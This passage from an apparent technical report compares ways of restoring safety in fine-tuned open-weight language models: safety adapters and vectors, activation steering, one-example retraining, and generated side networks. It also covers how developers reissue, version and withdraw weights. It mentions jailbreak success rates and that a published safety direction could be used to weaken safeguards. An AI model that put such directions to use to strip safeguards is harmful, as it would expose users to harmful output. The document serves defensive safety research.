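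|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, aligned base | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Eight other Llama models | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| The same eight with the adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, aligned base | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Four Qwen derivatives | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
| The same four with the adapter | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

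Fine-tuning had lowered safety by 4.9 points in the Llama family and general ability by almost twice as much. In the Qwen family, average safety had risen slightly, and the main change was a 20-point fall in the share of harmless requests the models accepted. An operator of one of those Qwen models would have had more reason to complain about refusals than about harmful answers.

The Llama averages also include the version that Meta released before instruction training, which is an ancestor of the aligned base rather than a derivative and had the largest loss. Excluding it lowers the average loss from 4.2 points to about 2.6 for the seven derivatives.

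### What the adapter recovered

The adapter raised the Llama models' average by 2.3 points, or about 55% of the gap between them and the aligned base. It raised the Qwen models' average by 2.8 points, or 36% of the gap. These percentages overstate the repair, because the adapter reduced neither family's largest loss. The Llama models had lost the most in general ability, and the adapter restored none of it. Their average recovered because safety rose 8.5 points, to well above the aligned base's score. The Qwen models had lost the most in accepting harmless requests, and the adapter made that 1.9 points worse.

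The Llama safety gain is the useful result for an operator who mainly wants fewer harmful answers. The side effects are hard to judge on models this small. The Llama aligned base scored only 16.9 for general ability, so there was little for an adapter to damage.

The choice of prompts and layers makes a large difference. Han and Takahashi tried six ways of extracting the direction. One, which followed earlier research in using a single direction for every layer at full strength, raised the Qwen models' cyber score by 26.8 points but cut the share of harmless requests accepted to 4.6%. These harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but a model that refuses 95% of them is unlikely to stay in use.

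The averages also don't show that the adapter lowered the overall scores of three of the eight Llama models, two of which had scored above the aligned base without it. For one of the three, Vikhr-Instruct, the researchers replaced the harmless prompts used in extraction with ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, and the adapter's overall effect changed from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5. The same change helped a Qwen model that its maker had trained on harmful data. The adapter had reduced the model's acceptance of harmless requests by 4.2 points, but now increased it by 4.5, though the safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

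The results were weaker on larger models. Han and Takahashi tested four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, using one version of the adapter with λ at 0.4. The table shows the average change in points.

| Models | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests accepted | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B derivatives | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B derivatives | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

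The Llama models recovered about 10% of their average gap, and the Qwen models fell slightly further behind. The adapter still improved safety in both families, but operators using it would find their models refusing customers. A weaker setting or different harmless prompts might give a better balance at this size. Four models per family are too few for a firm conclusion.

All of these scores depend on three AI judges, which labelled the answers by majority vote. The three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers. When Han and Takahashi used a single judge instead, the safety gain on the small models could turn into a loss. In one case the label changed from refusal to acceptance although the model had declined both times. The direction of the main results is more believable than their exact size.

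The test conditions also somewhat favored the adapter. The prompts used to find directions and the prompts used for testing came from the same benchmarks, so the scores do not show how well the fix handles unfamiliar kinds of request. Every model ran with a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, and many operators do not use such a prompt.

### Adding safety back by arithmetic

Han and Takahashi compared their adapter with two earlier methods that also prepare a fix once and reuse it across a family. One of them, RESTA, treats safety as something that a person can add to the weights. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, began with an aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat and made a deliberately unsafe copy by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives a safety vector:

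δ = aligned weights − unsafe weights

To repair a derivative, they add a fraction of this vector to it:

repaired weights = derivative weights + γδ

The reasoning is that fine-tuning does two things at once. It moves the model towards its new task, and it also moves it some distance backwards along δ. If that distance is λ (a different quantity from the strength setting in the Safety Direction Adapter), then

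derivative weights = ideal weights − λδ

repaired weights = ideal weights − (λ − γ)δ

When γ equals λ, the damage cancels out. A smaller γ leaves some of the damage in place, and a larger one makes the model more cautious than it originally was. Nobody knows λ for a given derivative, so Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for all of them. Subtracting the model as it was before alignment would have avoided the need to make an unsafe copy, but the resulting vector would have mixed helpfulness with safety, because alignment training teaches both.

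On three existing safety tests, RESTA cut the average rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models fine-tuned by updating all the weights. The models kept most of their skill at their new tasks, which included coding, mathematics and following instructions in Chinese and Hindi.

A full safety vector has one number for every weight in the model, so for Llama-2-7B it adds another 13.5 GB, as much as a complete replacement. *LSSF* (2026) describes a variant that adds back only the low-rank part of the vector, which in principle would fit in a file the size of an adapter.

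Similar arithmetic can correct a task adapter that has already been trained. *Safe LoRA*, a method from 2024, subtracts unaligned weights from aligned ones, layer by layer. Where a LoRA update points too far away from that difference, the method keeps only the part of the update that lies in the space the difference defines. This requires no training or safety data, but it does require both the aligned and unaligned versions of the base model. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed the correction in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B in up to 35%.

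### Steering the model while it runs

The other method in the comparison, SafetyLock (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*), adjusts the model's internal state instead of its weights. A language model's layers contain attention heads, small units that relate each word to earlier ones. For each head, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the head's output. They kept the heads with the most accurate classifiers (24 in Llama-3-8B) and calculated the average difference between each head's outputs for safe and unsafe answers. As the model writes, software adds a multiple of that difference to the head's output.

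Zhu and colleagues reported that this cut harmful answers from about 60% to below 1% in models fine-tuned on toxic data, and that the models still answered 98.1% of normal requests, down from 99.4%. Preparing the directions took two to ten minutes, and applying them to a derivative took less than a hundredth of a second.

It did much worse in Han and Takahashi's tests on the eight Llama-3.2-1B models:

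| Fix | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests accepted | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

In Han and Takahashi's tests, SafetyLock almost halved the share of harmless requests accepted and left the models with hardly any general ability. Zhu and colleagues had originally tested it on models of 8 to 123 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned themselves. A setting that suits those models may be far too strong for a public derivative with one billion parameters, and Han and Takahashi did not tune it. Their result is therefore better evidence against reusing a fix at a fixed strength than against SafetyLock itself.

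RESTA tied with the Safety Direction Adapter on average. It improved safety less but slightly increased the number of harmless requests accepted, so an operator worried about over-refusal could reasonably prefer it. The clearer advantage of the newer Safety Direction Adapter is that it fits in a file of a megabyte or two that an operator can load and unload, whereas RESTA's vector is as large as the model.

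The two teams also disagree about why a fix made for the base should work on a derivative. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning left the relevant patterns almost unchanged in the Llama-3-8B models they examined. Han and Takahashi compared each derivative's refusal direction with its base's, using a measure that equals 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. In the small Llama family, the values ranged from 0.18 to 1.00.

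The adapter still worked on the models that had drifted furthest. The model at 0.18 gained 6.5 points overall, while a Qwen coding model at 0.97 gained 0.1. An operator therefore cannot tell from this measure whether the adapter will help and has to run the safety tests. Han and Takahashi recommend running them before any high-stakes release.

### Repairing each derivative separately

A fix made once for a model family is not tailored to what a particular derivative has learned. Other methods do some work on each derivative, which takes more resources but might avoid the uneven results that the shared adapter produced.

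The simplest repair is more training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models that had lost their safeguards on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. Ten passes over this example took a minute or two of GPU time on Llama-2-7B. The table shows how often three other models complied with harmful requests before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and after the repair.

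| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair returned each model to its original level of safety or slightly better, so a model that started with weak safeguards, like Mistral-7B, still had weak ones. The wording of the example also mattered. In a test on Llama-2-7B, a general refusal reduced harmful answers to zero, while a refusal about malware left them at 16.4%.

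Zhang and colleagues, who presented the work at ICLR, offer an explanation for this surprising effect of a single example. Training changes the weights according to a gradient, which gives the size and direction of the adjustment to each one. The researchers broke down the gradient from a single refusal and found that 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of its strength, depending on the model. The gradient from one example also overlapped heavily with the average over all 256 of their candidates, which means that different refusals push the model in nearly the same way. This also helps to explain why a low-rank adapter can carry a safety fix.

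A model that has learned to refuse from one example might refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues found that task performance and general knowledge barely changed, but they did not test specifically for over-refusal. An independent test in *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses when it applied the one-example repair to 12 derivatives of Llama-3-8B. The repair cut harmful answers on one test from 22.4% to 0.7%, but average accuracy on the derivatives' own tasks fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. Half of the models were almost unaffected, while one trained on science questions dropped from 86.6% to 18.8%. The average loss on Qwen2-7B was smaller, from 73.0% to 66.6%.

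Aliev and colleagues were testing a competing method and may not have found its best settings. But an operator without time to tune a repair could easily get the same result.

An alternative, HyperSafe, leaves the derivative's weights unchanged. It attaches a small side network that reads the model's internal state as it processes a prompt and scores the prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 1. If the score passes a threshold, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the model answers as usual. This resembles the filters that companies publish as separate models, except that the side network is specific to one derivative and uses calculations the derivative already performs.

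Training a side network for every derivative would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues trained another network to generate them. The generator takes as input a fingerprint of the derivative, which is the average state of each layer over 50 prompts typical of its task. It then produces the side network's weights in a single pass, without any safety data. Each base model has its own generator. To build it, they fine-tuned the base on 18 datasets, trained a side network for each resulting model, and trained the generator to reproduce those side networks from the fingerprints.

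They then tested it on derivatives that the generator had never seen. For every derivative of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the average rate of harmful answers fell from between 19% and 31% to below 1%. Average task accuracy fell by less than one point, though two of the Llama derivatives lost more than three points. A side network generated for a LoRA fine-tune also worked on a model trained on the same task by updating all its weights.

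These are the strongest figures of any method here, but the harmful test prompts were mostly undisguised requests. The accuracy tests used ordinary questions, which are easier to tell apart from harmful ones than the borderline requests in Han and Takahashi's benchmarks. The side network is also large for an add-on. At 3% to 4% of the model's size, it would be roughly half a gigabyte for an 8-billion-parameter model. The operator's software also has to be able to run it.

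SafeGene falls between a shared adapter and a separate repair. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, start with an aligned model and a copy whose safety they have deliberately weakened. They train a LoRA adapter on the weakened copy until it imitates the aligned model's answers to harmful requests, while also training it to keep answering harmless ones. They then drop the layers that respond least selectively to harmful text. The result is one adapter for the family. For each derivative, a short round of training on a few safety examples adjusts one number per layer, which sets how strongly the adapter acts there:

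ΔW = α × BA

Every α starts at 1, and training penalises large departures from it. In tests on five model families and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 32.2% to 39.9%. SafeGene lowered it to 28.4% and left task accuracy at about 90%. On Qwen2.5-7B, 33.8% of answers were unsafe with SafeGene, compared with 40.6% with Safe LoRA.

Most of this benefit came from the shared adapter rather than from adjusting α for each derivative. On one safety test with Qwen2.5-7B, the fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers to 49.6% of requests on average. The shared adapter with every α left at 1 cut this to about 36%, and adjusting α lowered it by roughly another 1.4 points. A developer could therefore publish the adapter alone and give most operators nearly the full effect, although more than a quarter of harmful requests would still get unsafe answers.

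The rates in these papers are not comparable. Aliev and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested Llama-3-8B on prompts from the BeaverTails collection and used the same automatic judge, but before any fine-tuning, the first team measured 4.0% unsafe answers and the second 40.7%. They may have used different prompts or text-generation settings. Whatever the cause, it affects the measured rates more than the choice of repair method does, so an operator choosing between fixes would need to test them all under the same conditions.

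### Versions, quantised copies and other adapters

An adapter can be relied on only with the weights it was made for. Han and Takahashi found that the refusal directions of the small Llama and Qwen models were essentially unrelated, so there is no reason to expect a Llama adapter to work on Qwen, even if someone converts it to the right shape. An adapter can also fail to fit a modified model from the same family. The maker of one Qwen3.5-27B derivative had pruned parts of its structure to save space, so some of its matrices no longer fitted the adapter. Software applied the adapter only to the matrices that still fitted, and the model's overall score fell by 2.8 points.

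A mismatch in matrix size is easy to detect. But two releases of a model often have matrices of the same size with different numbers in them, so an adapter made for one will load on the other without an error, and the operator would believe the fix was in place. To prevent this, the developer would have to state exactly which weight files the adapter fits, preferably with a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents), and the loading software would have to check that the files match.

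Quantisation can also erase an adapter's smaller changes, because it rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart and an adapter moves a weight from 0.020 to 0.023. If the operator merges the adapter and then quantises the model, that weight goes back to 0.020. Loading the adapter at run time avoids this, but the adapter then acts on weights that differ slightly from the ones it was calculated for. People often train and run ordinary LoRA adapters on quantised models, so the problem may be minor. But the Safety Direction Adapter is designed to make only a small change, and its published scores for fine-tuned models don't guarantee similar results on a four-bit copy.

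Many operators already use an adapter for their own task. Adding a safety adapter gives

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Adapters can be added in any order, but their combined effect is not simply the sum of their separate effects, because each layer's output feeds the next. The task adapter may make the model more likely to comply in the same situations where the safety adapter makes it more likely to refuse. SafeGene's results are reassuring about combining one task adapter with one safety adapter, but they do not cover several safety adapters for different flaws. Learned prefixes interfered badly with each other when Arif and colleagues combined them. A developer who issues a second safety adapter should test it with the first one attached.

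Operators can detach an adapter as easily as they attached it. If a fix makes a company's chatbot start turning away customers, the company can unload the file, restore the old behaviour within minutes and wait for a better version. Hostile operators can unload it too, and merging the adapter into the weights does not stop them while the original files are still available. Han and Takahashi also warn that people could use a published safety direction to weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them, and they plan to review the risk of misuse when they release theirs.

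The paper assumes the attacker is a member of the public who is using someone else's chatbot and cannot remove the adapter. It tests the adapter against fixed lists of harmful prompts and leaves adaptive attacks such as PAIR and GCG for later work.

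## Reissued weights and withdrawn versions

Reissued weights are harder to undo than an adapter, which an operator can detach in minutes. The developer retrains the model and publishes a complete new set of files, so the fix is part of the weights themselves. The new model runs at the same speed as the old one and in the same software. But the operator has to download all the files again, about 24 GB for Google's Gemma 4 12B, and retraining can change the model's behaviour in unintended ways.

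### How a developer retrains a model

The developer first collects, from user reports, outside researchers and red teams (testers who try to make a model misbehave), prompts that trigger the flaw. Staff write variations on each prompt so that the model learns more than the reported wording, and pair each one with the answer the model should have given. They also add harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, with helpful answers. Without these, a model can lower its training loss by refusing anything that looks similar.

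Training only on the new examples tends to erode other skills, so the developer mixes them with older data. If a share p of the examples comes from the repair set, training looks for the weights W that minimise

Loss(W) = (1 − p) × average loss on old data + p × average loss on repair data

If p is too small, the flaw may remain, and if it is too large, the model may become over-cautious or lose ability, so developers usually try several values. They can use the same training methods that Arif and colleagues used for learned prefixes, but training can now change every weight in the model. Starting from the released weights keeps the cost low, but if the flaw comes from the original training data, the developer may have to return to an earlier stage and repeat much more of the work.

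The old and new models then answer the same test prompts, but a small test can miss both harmful answers and over-refusal. If the new model's true failure rate is r, the chance that it gives no harmful answers to n prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A model with no failures on 300 prompts could therefore still have a failure rate of 1%, which would mean about 100 harmful answers a day in a service that receives 10,000 such prompts daily. On 300 harmless prompts, a rise in refusals from 2% to 4% is a change from six to twelve, which could easily be chance.

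Microsoft called this process "break-fix" when it trained Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models from 2024. Its red team attacked a version of the model, the training staff added data aimed at the weaknesses it found, and they repeated the cycle several times. Microsoft reported that harmful content in red-team tests fell by about 75% on average. The cycle took place before release, so the figure is evidence about retraining, not about how a repair spreads among operators.

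DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and a retrained version, R1-0528, in May. The company reported that the new version made things up 45–50% less often in tasks such as summarising and rewriting. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models and found R1-0528 the most resistant to jailbreaks, but it still complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The retraining seems to have considerably reduced a harmful default behaviour but left most of the jailbreak problem in place.

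*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the new version of R1 as a major update that brought it back close to the best closed models. Safety was not the main reason for the update. The performance gain probably helped the new version spread, since operators who didn't care about made-up summaries still had a reason to switch.

### Three ways to publish new weights

DeepSeek published R1-0528 under a new name in a separate repository and left the January version in place. This is the clearest method, because people can tell from the name which version they have. But software that loads "DeepSeek-R1" keeps loading the January weights until its operator learns about the new version and changes the name in the settings.

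A developer can also put the new files in the old repository. Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository using Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Every upload creates a revision called a commit, with a 40-character identifier, and the label "main" normally points to the latest one. Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini this way in June 2024. The model card compared the old and new weights on following instructions, producing structured output and reasoning, and gave the earlier commit's identifier for anyone who wanted to keep using that version. This was a good change log by the standards of the field, although it did not compare safety scores.

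The least common method is to publish only the difference between the two sets of weights:

Δ = new weights − old weights

An operator who has the old files adds Δ to them to get the new model. Vicuna's developers first released their Llama-based model as a Δ because Meta's licence did not allow them to redistribute the original weights, and they supplied a script to do the addition.

A difference file saves space only if most of the weights stay the same. Gemma 4 12B has about 12 billion weights at two bytes each. If retraining changed 1% of them, the file would need two bytes for each changed value and about four for its position, or 120 million × 6 = 720 MB. If more than a third of the weights changed, the file would be larger than the model. Ordinary retraining changes most of the weights slightly, so the developer would have to restrict the training to get a small file. One way is to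 allow only a low-rank change, which makes the difference file effectively a LoRA adapter.

Difference files have another possible use, which is to repair derivatives. If a fine-tuned model equals the old weights plus a task change T, then

(old weights + T) + Δ = new weights + T

The operator would get the developer's repair and keep their own training. The sum is exact, but the combined model may not behave as intended, because fine-tuning optimised T for the old weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues added a similar difference, called a safety vector, to fine-tuned Llama-2 models, and it worked fairly well. Adding Δ to a quantised copy is less practical, because rounding can erase small changes, as it can with a merged adapter.

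| Way of publishing | Example | What the operator downloads | Who gets the fix without acting | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | The full model | Nobody | Load the old name |
| New revision, same name | Phi-3-mini, June 2024 | The full model | Operators whose software follows "main" | Load the earlier commit |
| Difference file | Vicuna, 2023 | Up to the size of the model, or a little more | Nobody | Keep the old files |

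### Pinned and offline copies

The closest an open-weight developer can come to pushing an update is to publish a new revision under the same model name. Transformers, a widely used library for loading models from Hugging Face, uses the latest revision on the "main" branch unless the operator chooses another. When the software starts with an internet connection, it checks for a new revision and downloads any files that have changed. A server that is already running keeps the old weights in memory until it restarts, which could be months later.

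An operator can turn this off by pinning, which means giving the identifier of one commit instead of following "main". The software then loads the same files whatever the developer uploads later. Pinning keeps a model's behaviour from changing after a company has tested it, and helps other people repeat a scientist's experiment. It also protects against an attacker who takes over a developer's account and replaces the files. When a repository contains program code as well as weights, Transformers displays a warning that recommends pinning.

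Pinning a model to a fixed version is good security practice, but it blocks safety fixes as effectively as it blocks malicious files. The most careful operators may therefore get an unannounced fix later than a hobbyist who kept the default setting, which loads the latest version. If the developer announces the fix, these operators are also the most likely to read the announcement and switch to the new version.

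Copies on a local disk are even more isolated from changes to the published weights. *Gemma 4 12B Instruct — FP4 for Mila* is a 6.33 GB quantised copy of Google's model for a program called Mila. Only installation uses the network. The program checks each file against a published checksum and stores it locally, which guarantees that the operator gets the files the packager intended. Google's uploads therefore cannot change the copy until the packager quantises the new weights and publishes new checksums, and the operator installs the result.

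Pinning a commit can also fail, because a repository's owner can "squash" its history, which merges all the earlier commits into one and removes the separate versions. The security company Protect AI lists the revisions of one of Google's earlier models in *google / gemma-3-4b-it* (2025), and the list begins with a squash. Protect AI scanned that revision on 12 March 2025, the day Google released Gemma 3, so Google was probably tidying up uploads from before the launch. If a developer squashed the history months after release, operators who had pinned an old commit and not kept the files could lose the version they had tested.

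The later entries on Protect AI's list are four edits to the description or chat template and an addition to the generation settings, with no mention of the weights. People notice when a developer replaces the weights of a published model without renaming it.

### The Gemma 4 replacement of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, users of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, saw in the commit history that Google had replaced the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B and changed other files in the repository. According to Techyon's *Google Updates Gemma 4 12B Model Weights on Hugging Face* (2026), an unsigned summary of the discussion, Google had not published a change log or a reason. The update could have fixed a bug or adjusted how the model follows instructions, and nobody outside Google could tell whether it had anything to do with safety.

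Someone with both sets of files could have learned a little more. Subtracting one set from the other shows which layers changed and by how much, and running the same tests on both might reveal a difference in behaviour. But the tester would have to guess what to test, because ordinary questions would probably not show, for example, that Google had closed a jailbreak.

People who had made quantised copies had calculated their files from the old weights, so a packager who wanted to be up to date had to download the new model, convert it again and upload every version. bartowski's *gemma-4-12B-it-GGUF* offers 25 versions, from 4.71 GB to 23.83 GB, or about 197 GB in total. bartowski makes them with an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, so that rounding does the least damage to those weights. New weights may require a new matrix as well.

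bartowski did update the files. The notice on the page reads "Updated to latest model release from Google" and has no date, but it probably refers to the June replacement. It does not describe the change. Google had given no explanation for bartowski to pass on, so a user deciding whether to download another 8 GB had only the word "latest" to go by.

Another packager accidentally added to the confusion. At 4:06 p.m. Pacific time the same day, OsaurusAI's *Gemma 4 12B-it* (2026) announced a rebuilt copy with "the verified Gemma 4 12B fix" and asked earlier users to delete theirs and download it again. The fault it described was OsaurusAI's own mistake of compressing the table that turns tokens into vectors as if it were an ordinary weight matrix. The new build left that table at 16 bits. A user who had heard about Google's new weights that morning could easily have mistaken one fix for the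 other. OsaurusAI also did not specify whether it had started from Google's old weights or the new ones.

Still, unlike Google, OsaurusAI gave its users a time, a description of the fault and an instruction. Anyone could check the date on their file to see whether they had the bad version.

Palo Alto Networks (2026) lists the version history of Unsloth's widely used copy of Google's model in a security database. In one entry, Unsloth explains that it changed the precision of a component for images and audio to stop numbers overflowing. But four entries in a row contain only "Upload folder using huggingface_hub", a generic message that names the upload tool. Any of those four uploads could have included Google's new weights, but the list doesn't show whether one did.

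Most downloads bypassed the smaller packagers. Hugging Face at one point showed 2.87 million downloads for Google's own copy, while bartowski's page recorded 2,777 in a month and OsaurusAI's 703. Operators who loaded the model directly from Google without pinning a version would have received the replacement automatically at their next restart. This distributes a fix quickly, but it would have distributed a mistake just as quickly, and operators who saw their model behave differently on 4 June had no notice explaining why.

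### What a version number is worth

Google's silence was not unusual. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined how the makers of 52,227 language models named and changed them. Software developers often use semantic versioning, in which the version number shows what kind of change was made. A move from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 is a small repair that should break nothing, while a move to 2.0.0 may require other programs to change. Hugging Face has no such system, and makers put whatever they like in a model's name.

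Only 3,471 of the models, or 6.64%, had a version number in their names. About two-thirds of those used whole numbers such as v2, and the rest used smaller steps such as v1.1. The repositories contained almost 1.3 million recorded changes, 41% of them to weight files. Many of these must have been first uploads or snapshots saved automatically during training, but weights on the hub still change far more often than names do.

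To compare neighbouring versions, the researchers then sampled 330 models with whole-number versions and 288 with smaller steps, and looked for the version before or after each one in the same owner's account. They could not find one for 57% of the first group and 65% of the second. The owner may have deleted it, renamed it or never published it. If the earlier version is missing, an operator cannot go back to it or compare it with the later one.

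| What differed between paired versions | Whole-number versions (v1 to v2) | Smaller steps (v1.1 to v1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | 67% | 48% |
| Model card | 71% | 80% |
| Underlying base model | 13% | 0% |

The researchers based the weight-file figures only on file size. Retraining changes the values of the weights but not their number, so a retrained model saved at the same precision takes up almost exactly the same space. A safety fix of the kind Microsoft or DeepSeek made would therefore have counted as no change, while a model merely saved at a different precision would have counted as changed. The true share of versions with new weights could be well above 67% and 48%, and the figures are a poor guide to how many versions contain retraining.

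The evidence about what version numbers mean is firmer. Ajibode and colleagues read the descriptions of versions whose weight files had changed and sorted the changes into nine categories. They found no statistically significant difference in the mix of categories between major and minor versions, and suggest that makers often pick the numbers arbitrarily. When one 70-billion-parameter model went from v0.2 to v0.3, its weights changed, but its description changed only in the model's name.

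They also found that many makers put each version in a separate repository, so an operator whose software follows "main" in the v1 repository will never receive a fix released as v2.

Many models on Hugging Face are also kept on GitHub, a site where developers store program code, and a correction made on GitHub can fail to reach Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, followed 325 families of models that used both sites. Work on GitHub typically concerned training code and performance, while work on Hugging Face concerned descriptions and the files needed to run the model. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites overlapped little, and often one site was inactive while work continued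 on the other.

The maker of an Indonesian language model, for example, opened its Hugging Face page in June 2020 and didn't update it for three months. During that time, the maker continued to work on GitHub, correcting names, changing the base model in the code and adding a training script. In September, the maker brought only some of these changes to Hugging Face. Anyone who had downloaded the model in August would have had no sign that its maker was still working on it.

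This study measured when people were active on each site but did not trace individual corrections from one to the other, so Ajibode and colleagues regard the delays as a lower bound. The timing of activity also cannot show whether a correction to training code has reached the published model, which does not change until someone runs the training again and uploads the result.

The largest developers are not much more forthcoming. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual score out of 100 for how much AI companies disclose, gave 13 companies an average of 40.69, down from 58 the year before. The index covers versioning, and Amazon, for example, did not disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models. The total score also covers subjects from training data to energy use, so it is only a rough guide to whether a company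 would explain a change in its weights.

Developers that published weights were not always open about other things. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives IBM a score of 95 and AI21 Labs 66, but DeepSeek only 32 and Alibaba 26, and Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year. Alibaba and Meta make two of the model families with the most derivatives. Even the index's list of scored models, in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), includes "DeepSeek-R1" without a date, although by then the name could refer to the weights from January or those from May.

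### Withdrawing a version

A developer who cannot or does not want to repair a model can stop offering it, although a popular model is much harder to remove. Repositories disappear from Hugging Face fairly often, for various reasons. During their 2024 study, Ajibode and colleagues lost access to 95 of their 52,227 models, about one in 550.

A team at Microsoft released the WizardLM-2 family in April 2024 and took the weights down about a day later. The team explained that it had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a required step, and said it would put the models back once it had done the tests. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and the licence allowed redistribution. They uploaded copies under their own accounts, packagers made quantised versions, and hosting firms began to serve the largest model. Microsoft did not restore the official version. The untested weights therefore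 stayed in use after the withdrawal had removed the one page where Microsoft could have published test results or a corrected model.

Runway, which makes video tools, released the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and withdrew it in August 2024 by deleting its Hugging Face page. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train the model, contained links to child sexual abuse material. They recommended that distributors stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible. Runway gave no reason for the withdrawal, so any connection with the Stanford report is a guess.

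Because so many programs fetched the model by name, the deletion had an immediate effect. Software that tried to download "runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" got an error, while machines with a saved copy kept working. Other users soon put up a mirror on Hugging Face, and people repaired their programs by changing one line. The deletion reached many of the operators who were still downloading the model, which few safety fixes do. But Runway had no replacement to offer them, so they looked for the same weights elsewhere.

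In 2025, Google withdrew Gemma only from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, had complained that Gemma invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her and cited links that did not support it. Google said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download the weights. The withdrawal removed access for the casual users most likely to believe a made-up answer, but every copy of the model still had the tendency to make things up.

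These withdrawals differed in how much they could achieve. Google controlled the AI Studio servers, so it could end the use of Gemma there. Runway could interrupt downloads but could not stop people from using copies they already had. Microsoft acted within about a day and was still too late to stop copies from spreading, which suggests that speed alone does not help much when enthusiasts are waiting for a release. A withdrawal may still deter people who wouldn't look for a mirror.

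### When the safer version is less useful

Even a well-publicised new version helps only if people want it. Stability AI, which funded much of the work on Stable Diffusion, released version 2.0 in November 2022, about a month after version 1.5. It had used an automatic filter to remove sexual images from the training data. A model trained on few such images is bad at producing them, and an operator cannot change that with a setting, so filtering is a more durable safeguard than a refusal.

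Many users complained that the model could no longer draw nudes, was worse at human bodies in general, and no longer responded to the names of celebrities and favourite artists. The filter had been so strict that it removed many harmless pictures of people. About two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a much looser filter. Much of the community stayed with version 1.5 anyway, which was still among the most downloaded image generators on Hugging Face when Runway removed it in 2024.

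Some users plainly rejected version 2 because it was safer, but Stability AI had changed several other things at the same time. Version 2 used a different text encoder, the component that interprets the written description. The new encoder had been trained on different data and recognized fewer artists' names, so the loss of artistic styles, one of the main complaints, had little to do with the removal of sexual images. Stability AI had also trained version 2 from scratch instead of repairing version 1.5, and old prompts gave different results even on innocent subjects.

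The change of encoder also made version 2 incompatible with the large stock of fine-tuned models and other extensions that users had begun to build for the 1.x versions by late 2022. Users who had collected these extensions would have had a reason to stay with the older versions even if the new model had been better in every respect. That reason became stronger as users built more extensions for version 1.5.

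Operators of language models face a similar problem. A company that has fine-tuned a model on its own documents loses that training if it switches to the developer's new weights. It has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result, or try to add its old weight changes to the new weights. This may take a few days if the developer has kept the same architecture and tokenizer. The company may well decide to wait if the flaw has not yet caused it any trouble.

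## What other people do to a model's safeguards

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model and publish the result, so an operator waiting for a developer's new weights may find that somebody else has already retrained the model. Access to the weights also lets people weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes on purpose and often without noticing.

### Two opposite repairs of DeepSeek-R1

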